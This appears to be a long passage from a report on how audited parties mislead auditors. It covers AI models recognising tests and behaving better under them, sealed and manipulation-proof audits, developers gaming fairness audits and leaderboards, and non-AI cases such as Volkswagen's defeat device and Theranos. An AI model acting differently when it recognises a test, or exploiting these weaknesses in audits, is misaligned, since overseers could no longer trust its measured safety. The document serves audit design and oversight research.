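The correction is exact for the variance of an average but only approximate for these ceilings. An auditor whose sample is entirely clean cannot estimate the correlation from it, because every outcome is the same. It is safer to count episodes instead of transcripts, or to draw one transcript from each of 299 randomly chosen episodes if the episodes are about equal in size. A developer may truthfully offer "three hundred randomly selected transcripts" that come from only thirty episodes and provide a tenth of the evidence that three hundred independent transcripts would.

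### When the model recognises the test

Even a random sample from a complete list misleads if the model behaves better under test, and the size of the error is easy to calculate. Suppose the model recognises a test with probability *d* and then cuts its failure rate by a fraction *e*. In the recognised tests it fails at a rate of *p*(1 − *e*), and in the others at its usual rate *p*. The auditor measures the average:

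*d* × *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*) × *p* = *p*(1 − *de*)

If *p* is 5%, *d* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.9, the auditor measures 5% × 0.28 = 1.4%. More draws make the auditor more certain of this figure but don't correct the error. This model passes the 59-draw test about 44% of the time, when it should pass less than 5%.

An auditor who knew *d* and *e* could correct the error by dividing by 0.28, turning a ceiling of 1% into one of 3.6%. But those values are hard to determine, although experiments have measured how often some models recognise tests. The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise any test. If tests that offer a temptation look especially artificial, the model may recognise nearly all the cases in which it would otherwise fail. The measured rate would then be about 0.5%, even if the model recognised few of the harmless tests.

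deVadoss calculates the effect on an audit of 400 cases with a limit of 5%, for models that cut their failures by 60% when they recognise a test. A model whose true failure rate is 6% should almost never pass, and it passes only 0.2% of the time if it recognises no tests. If it recognises half of them it passes 8.7% of the time, and if it recognises all of them, 74%. Even a model with a true rate of 10% passes 12% of the time if it recognises every test.

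### Sealed audits

Making tests more realistic lowers *d*. deVadoss proposes to do without separate tests altogether and examine a secret random part of the model's real work. This sealed audit has four steps:

1. Before the model starts work, the auditor picks at random which of the next *N* tasks to examine, for example 400 out of 100,000.
2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the selection, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the selection from it, and the auditor can't change the selection later.
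3. The model does all *N* tasks for its real users.
4. Independent judges decide whether the model failed in the selected tasks, and the auditor opens the envelope so that everyone can check that these were the tasks chosen at the start.

The model cannot tell which tasks were selected, so it cannot behave better on them. It is as likely to fail on a selected task as on any other, which makes the failure rate in the sample an unbiased estimate of the rate in use. The chance of wrongly certifying a system whose rate is at or above the limit stays below the level the auditor chose. In the calculation above, the model with a 6% failure rate passes a sealed audit 0.2% of the time, however good it is at recognising tests. The commitment also restrains the auditor, who might otherwise pick the tasks after seeing the results.

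The proof assumes that the model's actions depend only on its observations so far and on public information, and that the commitment is secure. In practice, someone must also be able to tell afterward whether a task went wrong, using a check the model can't detect. It may be easy to check whether a file still exists, but much harder to check whether legal advice was sound.

deVadoss leaves two attacks unanswered. A developer who controls the judges can corrupt the result at its source, and a system may change the traffic it receives, so that the next period's work differs from the work the auditor sampled. The numerical evidence is also entirely synthetic, with no language model involved. Sealing doesn't remove the earlier problems, either. The auditor needs a complete record of the *N* tasks, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks still takes about 30,000 draws to rule out. And because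 the audit uses real work, any harm it finds has already happened to somebody, which makes it a poor substitute for testing dangerous abilities before release.

### Models that change after the audit

A sample describes the model that produced it, but the developer may later replace that model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked whether an auditor could choose questions so that the result would still hold after such a change. They considered a company, such as a lender, whose model answers yes or no. The auditor wants to measure demographic parity, the difference between the shares of two groups that get a yes. The company may later switch to any other model of the same type that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate is within a chosen error of the true value for every model the company could switch to.

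Random sampling can fail this test badly. Suppose one group has 200 people and the lender approves them all. The auditor asks about 100 of them at random, sees 100 approvals and correctly estimates the approval rate at 100%. If the lender's type of model is flexible enough, the lender can then start rejecting the other 100, which lowers the approval rate to 50% while every answer the lender gave the auditor remains true.

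An auditor who knows how the model works can do better. If the lender approves everyone above some income, and the 200 people all have different incomes, eight well-chosen questions are enough to find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range. The lender then can't change its treatment of anyone without contradicting an answer. Yan and Zhang describe a procedure that needs the fewest questions in the worst case, but it is computationally intractable. They also give a practical version that needs nearly as few, though it has to train models of the same type as the audited one as it runs.

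Modern models are too flexible for this to help much. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that no way of choosing questions beats random sampling if a company's model could produce any pattern of answers. In that case, the auditor can't infer anything from one answer about the others, so the audit's precision depends only on the share of each group that the auditor asks about. If the auditor asks about 10% of each group, the possible values of demographic parity still span 1.8 of the full range of 2 (from −1 to +1). An auditor who doesn't know what type of model the company uses is in the same position.

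They also tested linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets about students, criminal defendants and incomes, with audits that covered 10% of each dataset. More flexible models left more room for manipulation. The most flexible ones left almost the full range open on the student and income data, while simple models left little room on the larger datasets.

Random sampling can still measure the model that the company runs today, but the answers alone can't guarantee how a later model will behave. For that guarantee, the auditor needs evidence that the model in use is still the one that gave the answers, or the right to test again.

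### Answers altered during the audit

A company can also leave its model unchanged and alter only what it tells the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms, and Japanese regulators were searching it for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. The regulators therefore saw fewer scam advertisements than they would have seen with searches Meta had not anticipated.

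A company may need to change very few of its answers. If an auditor sends 400 questions, half about each group, changing two answers can hide one percentage point of unfairness.

An auditor who already knows some of the correct answers can use them to catch answers a company has altered. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor holds a set of cases with correct answers and suspects manipulation if the company's answers are wrong too often. This works only if the company doesn't know what the auditor will accept as plausible, because otherwise it can always find a set of answers that looks both fair and honest.

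Private knowledge does not always stop a company from hiding unfairness. In experiments with US employment data and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, depending on how suspicious the auditor was. The researchers then set the auditor's tolerance by the error rate of the best model they could train and raised the number of questions from 100 to 5,000. When the task was to recognise whether a person is smiling, the unfairness a company could hide shrank towards zero. In the other cases they show, a company could still hide some unfairness at 5,000 questions. Honest models make more mistakes on hard tasks, so an auditor has to tolerate more errors, and a dishonest company can hide its changes among them.

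Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues instead keep the company from learning which of its answers the auditor sees. The company answers a large set of questions and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves a random subset through a cryptographic method that hides the selection. The auditor can check some of the company's answers against true ones it knows from elsewhere, for example from having used the public service as an ordinary customer.

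In tests on three datasets, this roughly doubled the chance of catching a company that tried to hide half its unfairness. With 50 known answers, the chance rose from 68% to 90% for racial differences in predictions about criminal defendants. On a dataset of hateful posts, where one group was very small, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

The doubling depends on the company being cautious. In the criminal-defendant case, the calculation assumes the company changes 156 answers, which removes the racial gap completely. A company could instead hide half of the gap across the whole set with about 78 changes. It would then pass about half the time, and the auditor would be no more likely to catch it than in an ordinary audit. The method's more certain benefit is that the company can no longer tailor its answers to the questions that count. The large set must still resemble the company's real work,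 since a company can behave well on that set and badly elsewhere.

### Audits that the developer can anticipate

Regulators often audit the same company repeatedly, so the company can learn the routine. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports one figure about its system in each of twelve rounds, of which the auditor checks only some, usually four. The company wants to overstate the figure by five percentage points.

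If the company knows which rounds the auditor will check, it reports honestly in those and overstates in the rest, and the auditor never catches it. When the auditor drew four rounds at random and kept them secret, it caught the company in all 30 simulations, on average within about three rounds, even when the company tried to guess the schedule. But the company was overstating in at least eight of the twelve rounds. A company that overstated in only one round would have a two-in-three chance of escaping detection.

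The company can also avoid detection by supplying less evidence. The auditor allows for sampling error, and at a reported rate of 50% the allowance is 3.1 percentage points for a report based on 1,000 cases and 9.8 for one based on 100. A company that shrinks its sample can therefore overstate its rate by five points in every round without being flagged, however often the auditor checks. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed this at the first check, but that rule would also flag an honest company with few cases to report. The simulation has no language models and gives the company no costs or penalties, so it shows which tricks work against which rules, but not how often real companies use them.

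Developers may respond to an audit by changing what they fix. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), an auditor publishes statistics on several kinds of harm, with random noise added to protect the people in the data. Making some statistics more accurate makes others less accurate, and the auditor can follow up on only some of them. A developer who knows the auditor's priorities focuses its repairs on the harms that the auditor can see best.

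In one worked example, three harms are equally common, but the first matters three times as much as each of the others. If the auditor watches all three equally, 84% of each remains after the developer's repairs. If the auditor concentrates on the first, 69% of that harm remains, along with 95% of the other two. The auditor accepts this trade because the first harm matters more.

The measure of success is the harm that remains, weighted by its importance and by how poorly the auditor can observe it. In simulations, planning for the developer's response reduced this measure by 5–14% compared with giving every harm equal attention when all harms mattered equally, and by 20–44% when some mattered more. In the latter case, it also did 13–20% better than giving each harm attention in proportion to its importance. At the tightest privacy setting, the plans performed about the same. In the model,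 the developer knows the auditor's priorities and responds to them perfectly, but nobody has yet tested whether real developers do.

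## Field studies and staged inspections outside AI

Researchers have measured how audited parties in other industries respond to real inspections. This required comparing the official evidence with evidence the audited party did not control, such as a surprise repeat measurement, satellite readings or a regulator's archive. The difference shows how misleading the official evidence was.

### Auditors hired by the factories they inspect

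The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons of the year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a randomised trial of 473 factories over two years. About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, four things changed:

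- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings at the same spots without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats earned more than the rest.

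Under the old system, factories paid 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges repeated the measurements at the same factories, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. Auditors also reported some factories as much dirtier than they were, presumably because it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

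The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more willing to report violations at factories under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate depends on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

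The trial tested the four changes as a package because the sample was too small to test them separately, so it can't show how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This is weaker evidence that the pay had an effect, because it compares one period with another and something else may have changed at the same time.

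Duflo and colleagues also argue that random assignment of auditors and checks on their readings depend on each other. A factory can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checks the readings. If the factory chooses the auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of pollution control in China, illustrates the first problem. The assignment of air-monitoring firms to cities was unrelated to the cities' characteristics, but some cities then signed other contracts with their assigned firms. Air pollution fell around the time of the signings, as one would expect if the contracts bought favourable readings.

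Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment and double-checking, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of public policies. The trial did not estimate the effect of those two measures without the other two.

Much of the false evidence in Gujarat was invented, so the trial is mainly about forgery by auditors who depended on the audited party for their income, and less about factories controlling what auditors saw. Factories under both systems knew the audit dates in advance, and any of them could have turned on its filters or run its boiler more gently that day. An honest auditor would then have recorded an accurate but unrepresentative reading.

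### Cleaner air on monitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on particles in outdoor air and penalises areas that exceed them. Collecting and analysing filter samples is laborious, so many monitors run only every sixth day, on dates the EPA publishes a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days around 1,193 monitoring sites.

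Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. Nothing else in nature or business is likely to follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring calendar is the obvious explanation. In support of this, Zou found no such cycle around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. When a monitor that ran every sixth day closed, the gap around it disappeared, because pollution rose on what had been the monitored days.

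The gap depended on a county's recent pollution. If its fine-particle level had exceeded the annual limit in the previous month, pollution was more than 7% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. There was no gap when the level had recently been well below the limit. An auditor who knew only the 1.6% average would therefore underestimate the problem in the counties most likely to break the rules.

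It is less clear who was responsible. The satellite passes once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measures the whole column of air above squares ten kilometres wide, so it can't identify individual polluters. Zou suspects that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions, since they receive the monitoring results and suffer if their area fails. They were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on monitored days. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which usually run well below capacity and can more easily move production to another day.

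Every monitor reading in this case could be accurate and the results would still be biased, because polluters knew the monitoring dates in advance. Random dates would help, but field crews need notice, and a secret calendar drawn up at the start of the year might leak. More frequent monitoring also seems to help. Around monitors that ran every third day, the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Daily monitoring costs about twice as much per site as monitoring every sixth day ($41,000 a year against $21,000, by a 1993 estimate).

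Even continuous monitoring depends on where the monitors are placed. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* examined China's introduction of automated stations. Local governments concentrated their efforts near the stations, and pollution there fell by 3.2%. This benefited people living next to a station but made its readings a worse guide to the air elsewhere.

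### Inspections without warning

An unannounced inspection prevents people from preparing, but they still know when it is happening. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, makes such visits every 18 to 36 months. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* describes a study led by the physicians Michael Barnett and Anupam Jena of older patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. The researchers compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

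The 30-day death rate was 7.21% for patients admitted in ordinary weeks and 7.03% for those admitted during inspections. After adjustment for patient differences, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one extra death per 800 admissions in ordinary weeks. At major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that barely exclude zero (0.01 to 0.22 points for all hospitals). To check whether chance could explain the result, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The fall in deaths was larger with the real dates than with 99.5% of the shuffled ones.

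The cause is unknown, but the researchers suggest that doctors and nurses concentrated harder because someone was watching. The effect faded soon after the inspectors left. Most of the indicators inspectors look at, such as infections caught in hospital, did not measurably improve, so someone who compared only those across the weeks would have found little sign that staff were behaving differently.

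Surprise inspections gave the hospitals less opportunity for staging, but inspectors still saw them in a week when they were slightly safer than usual. The hospitals were not necessarily hiding anything, and their patients benefited from the extra care.

### Drug trials that doctors never saw

In the air and hospital studies, the audited party could change what happened during the inspection. Drug companies can instead choose which finished studies to publish, and doctors mostly read journals. But a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its main trials, including the failures, so researchers can compare the published trials with a nearly complete list.

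The psychiatrist Erick Turner's group compared the FDA's records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published literature in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008).

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

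A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 51, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive. Unpublished trials account for about half of the difference. If journals had published the same 51 trials with the FDA's judgments, 37 (73%) would have been positive. The rest of the difference came from 11 trials that the FDA had not judged positive but whose articles made them look successful.

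The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than they were, with an average benefit over a placebo 32% larger than in the FDA's data. They still did better than the placebo, so selection exaggerated a real effect. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the selection was the companies' doing, because journal editors may have rejected some of the negative trials.

Trial registration was meant to stop results from going unreported. Outsiders can see from a public register that a trial exists, which makes it harder for a sponsor to suggest that there may be no result to report. Leading medical journals have required registration since 2005. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, US law now requires sponsors of the trials it covers to register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to post summary results within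 a year of the trial's main completion date.

Reporting has improved since then. In a follow-up to the 2008 study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were openly reported, as before, and 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%) were too, compared with 11% for the older drugs (based on a count that differs by one trial from the 2008 table). Of the other eight negative trials, six never appeared in a journal, including five trials of vilazodone. The remaining two appeared only in a combined analysis, which used a different statistical method and reached a positive result.

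The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit also shrank, from 0.10 standard deviations to 0.05, and to about zero if one counts only the doses that the FDA clearly approved. The two newest drugs showed no sign of selective reporting. Turner and colleagues think that registration probably played a large part, but lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants came in the same years and may have had the same effect. With only four drugs, one company's habits can also change the figures a good deal.

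Registration is far from universal in medicine. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review of many earlier studies, estimated that the share of trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. The US register listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but the legal reporting duty did not apply to most of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

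The legal duty to post trial results does seem to increase reporting where it applies. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials of one class of diabetes drugs. Results had been posted for 110 of the 124 completed trials where the law required it, compared with 177 of the other 687. The two groups differ in other ways, including who funded them, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

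*Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work showing that some sponsors left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. Enforcement is weak. By the time of the 2022 follow-up, US authorities could have collected more than $5 billion in fines for missing results but had not done so. Even with a register, someone has to check it and act on what is missing.

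### Volkswagen: a car that recognised the test

The studies discussed so far measured selection across many factories, places or trials. Some individual inspections show in more detail how an audited party can mislead a careful inspector, and how others discovered the deception.

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions test. In that test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed and published sequence of speeds. The regulators saw real measurements, but Volkswagen hid software that used steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect when a test was under way. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and much less on the road.

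Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their 2014 report for the International Council on Clean Transportation found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests on rollers. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments or the roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

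The road tests revealed a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's air regulator retested them and still found excess emissions. Regulators then said they would not certify the company's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software that detected emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

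The researchers caught Volkswagen because they tested its cars under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. Testing more cars in the laboratory would not have worked, since all of them had software that detected laboratory tests. Even after the researchers' tests, getting an explanation took more than a year and a regulator with the power to keep cars off the market.

### Theranos: a demonstration on the wrong machine

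Theranos, a Californian company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, said its compact device could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Prospective investors visited its offices and gave a finger-prick sample in a room with the company's devices, and many left believing that one of those devices had analysed their blood. According to a 2018 complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Theranos often ran the samples on other manufacturers' machines because its own could not do all the tests on offer.

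The journalist John Carreyrou reports in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Theranos steered an official inspection of its laboratory. The laboratory had an upper floor with commercial machines and a lower one with the company's own devices. When a state inspector came in 2013, managers told staff not to enter or leave the lower floor. The inspector looked only at the upper floor, which was a real working laboratory but not the one that most needed inspecting.

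American laboratories must pass periodic checks in which an outside body sends them samples to analyse and compares the answers. A former employee, Tyler Shultz, complained to New York regulators in 2014 that Theranos was running these samples on commercial machines while it used its own devices for some patients. If so, even with good samples and a sound method, the outside body was checking the commercial machines rather than the devices used for those patients.

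Former employees exposed Theranos by talking to regulators and to Carreyrou, whose first article appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2015. Federal inspectors who examined the laboratory that autumn found failings that put patients in immediate danger. The company later voided two years of results from its devices, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

Theranos also lied outright, including about its finances, so this is not a pure case of curation. But visitors could have been misled even by a correct result, because the number on the investor's report was no evidence that the company's own device worked. An auditor could have found out which machine was used by following a sample from the finger to the machine that analysed it, or by asking for a complete list of tests and the machine used for each.

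### Theresienstadt: an inspection along a fixed route

The Nazi authorities used Theresienstadt, a walled town in occupied Czechoslovakia, as a ghetto and transit camp for Jews. About 33,000 people died there, and the SS deported almost 90,000 others to the east, where it murdered most of them. After the Nazis deported several hundred Danish Jews to Theresienstadt in 1943, the Danish government pressed for a visit. On 23 June 1944 the SS admitted Maurice Rossel of the International Committee of the Red Cross and two Danish officials.

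The SS had spent months preparing for the visit. Prisoners painted buildings, planted gardens and fitted out shops and a playground. In May the SS sent about 7,500 people to Auschwitz to make the town look less crowded. During the visit, SS officers escorted the visitors along a planned route, where prisoners had rehearsed their parts. The visitors saw a children's opera and met Paul Eppstein, the head of the Jewish council, whom the SS presented as the mayor. They had no chance to speak freely with prisoners.

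Much of what the visitors saw was real, including the gardens and the children's singing. The SS hid the hunger and disease, the parts of the town off the route and, above all, the transports. Rossel wrote a favourable report. He accepted the claim that Theresienstadt was a final destination from which the Germans did not normally deport people, although they had deported thousands the month before. The SS sent about 18,000 more people to Auschwitz that autumn.

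The evidence of the deception came from people and records outside the SS's control, not from anything on the tour. Two prisoners who had escaped from Auschwitz that April, Rudolf Vrba and Alfréd Wetzler, had already described the murder there of a large group from Theresienstadt. After the war, survivors' testimony and transport records documented the deportations and the preparations for the visit. Rossel nevertheless told the film-maker Claude Lanzmann in 1979 that he stood by his report.

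The visit is discussed here only as an example of an inspection, and it would be wrong to compare what the SS did with anything else in this subject. The inspectors looked hard at what was in front of them, but the most important facts concerned people who were no longer there. To learn those facts, Rossel would have needed a list of everyone who had arrived and the freedom to ask where each of them had gone. The visit also did harm by giving the SS a reassuring report from a trusted body. An inspector who cannot get acceptable terms may do better to refuse the visit, or to state the terms so plainly that no one can mistake the report for a finding that all is well.

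### Facebook: data with half the users missing

Social media companies hold the records that outsiders need to study them, so researchers depend on them much as auditors do on the companies they audit. From 2018 Facebook worked with an academic body, Social Science One, to give researchers data on how its users saw and shared web links. The researchers believed the data covered all of Facebook's American users. In 2021 it emerged that the data left out about half of them, those whose political leanings Facebook could not infer from their activity.

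Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the problem when he saw that the data did not match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook apologised to the researchers and blamed a technical error.

The people missing from the data were probably less interested in politics than those who remained, so a study of how political news spreads could easily have exaggerated its reach. Giglietto could detect the omission only because Facebook had published a second set of figures, and a company with something to hide might not have published them.

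### The 2020 election study: a platform that changed during the experiment

A later dispute concerned an experiment in which the researchers had much better access. Academics worked with Facebook's owner, now called Meta, during the 2020 US presidential election. For three months from late September, they replaced the algorithmically ranked feed of some randomly chosen users with one that showed the newest posts first. In results published in *Science* in 2023, the researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation. They also found that people with the newest-first feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

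In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had changed its ranking during the experiment. Meta introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, and Bagchi's team calculated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds then fell by at least 24%. Users who kept the normal feed were therefore seeing less misinformation than usual. Readers who took the study as evidence about Facebook's everyday algorithm might overestimate how well it limits misinformation.

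Meta replied that it had announced its election measures publicly at the time. That is a fair answer to any charge of secrecy, but the measures still limit what the experiment can show. The random assignment remains sound, so the study validly compares the newest-first feed with the ranking Meta used in those months. It can't show how that feed would have compared with the ordinary ranking. Bagchi and colleagues did not show that Meta changed its system to influence the study, and Meta had obvious reasons to act when facing a tense election.

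Michael Wagner, an academic whom the project had engaged as an independent observer, wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the research was rigorous, but he did not recommend it as a model for future work, because Meta had kept too much influence over what the researchers could study and how. The later dispute illustrates this problem, since the academics could choose which users got which feed but could not keep the platform unchanged during the study.

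### What trials and cases can each show

Randomised trials and large comparisons can measure how common a problem is and whether a remedy works, but the staged inspections can't do either. We know about Volkswagen and Theranos because someone exposed them, and nobody can count the misleading inspections that were never exposed. The cases also don't show which remedy would have worked best, since each happened only once. If Rossel had asked for a list of deportees, for example, the SS might have refused or supplied a false one.

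Individual cases are better than field studies at revealing methods of evasion that the studies were not designed to find. The Gujarat colleges repeated the auditors' measurements at the same outlets, so a factory with a second, secret drain could have passed both checks. The road tests and the Theranos employees provided a different kind of evidence, which showed what the official checks had missed.

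Trials also depend on cooperation. Gujarat's regulator helped design the new system and could require factories to take part. A party set on serious deception would be unlikely to agree to random assignment of its inspectors, so routine cheating is much easier to study than elaborate fraud. The 80% fall in false reports is good evidence about ordinary audit firms with bad incentives, but much weaker evidence about how a company would respond if accurate reports could ruin it.

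### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The numbers from these studies do not carry over to AI. Hospital staff may take more care when watched, but we cannot estimate from that whether or how much a language model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the test, whereas a model might learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. An auditor who found such behaviour could not conclude from it alone that the developer had cheated.

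Pollution is also easier to check from outside than a model's behaviour. A satellite can measure a factory's smoke, and anyone can buy a car and test its emissions on the road. Outsiders can observe far less of a model that a company uses only internally. The auditor may have to ask the developer for both the original evidence and the evidence used to check it, in which case comparing the two proves less. There is also a legal limit for nitrogen oxides and an agreed way to measure them, but nothing as settled for a model's tendency to deceive its users.

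Penalties differ too. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of the factories in the study, so the factories had good reason to care what an honest auditor would report. An AI developer that admits auditors voluntarily may face no penalty for a bad result, and could respond to stricter terms by ending the arrangement. Voluntary audits might therefore produce more accurate reports without improving developers' behaviour, whereas the factories in Gujarat polluted less.

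The Gujarat colleges could return to a factory ten days later and expect to find it much the same. But AI systems change so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. If a repeat measurement disagrees with the first, the cause might be an update rather than a false report, unless the auditor can establish that both measurements came from the same version.

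AI is easier to study than any of these industries in one respect. An auditor with enough access can give the same checkpoint the same task hundreds of times, with and without signs that the task is a test, and compare how it behaves. Researchers can't make this comparison in a hospital, because they can't rerun a week with the same patients and no inspectors.

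## Observed practice: which models, scores and demos AI developers show

Few outsiders can rerun a developer's models at will, so most of what outsiders know about curation in AI comes from comparing what developers published with other information that came to light. The most detailed comparison concerns a public leaderboard.

### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. A model with a 10-point lead is expected to win about 51% of contests, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

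*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased variants at once under invented names and let the site publish a rating only for the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 contests and asked the competing models who had made them. They found 27 unreleased variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for images. No academic laboratory appeared to be testing privately.

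These counts are minimums, although the method probably caught most of the variants that would name their maker. Of Meta's 43 variants, three identified themselves only once and three only twice. Ecologists use such counts to estimate how many species a survey has missed, by squaring the number seen exactly once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. Here that gives 9/6, or one or two missed variants. But the method could not detect variants that never named their maker, and the survey doesn't cover earlier months.

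Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this, and the paper lists the variants by name.

### What picking the best adds to a score

Suppose a developer tests ten identical variants, each with a true rating of 1,200, and chance in the voting gives each measured rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten measured ratings will average about 1,215, with the extra 15 points due entirely to luck.

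Now suppose the variants also differ in quality, with true ratings that average 1,200 and have a standard deviation of 30 points. The variant with the best measured rating will score about 1,249 on average and have a true rating of about 1,244, so only 5 of the 49 extra points are luck this time. A rival that submits a single model with a true rating of 1,230 will usually rank lower, even though its model is better than the first developer's average variant.

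Much of the dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion* is about the difference between these two cases. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. The paper's summary of its findings gives about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match. If the ratings are normally distributed, a 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27, so the simulated variants must have differed in quality as well as luck.

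LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It had simulated identical variants, and a rough calculation supports its figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the measured win rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 rating points. The highest of 50 such ratings will be too high by 2.25 standard errors on average, or about 14 points. The error then shrinks as visitors vote on the released model.

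LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the researchers' simulation mixes luck with real differences between models, and argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. The simulation does mix the two. But helping developers choose among their models does nothing for a rival who entered only one, and a variant that Arena's visitors prefer may not be better at anything else. Nobody outside Meta and LMArena can calculate how much Meta gained, because the ratings of Meta's private variants are not public.

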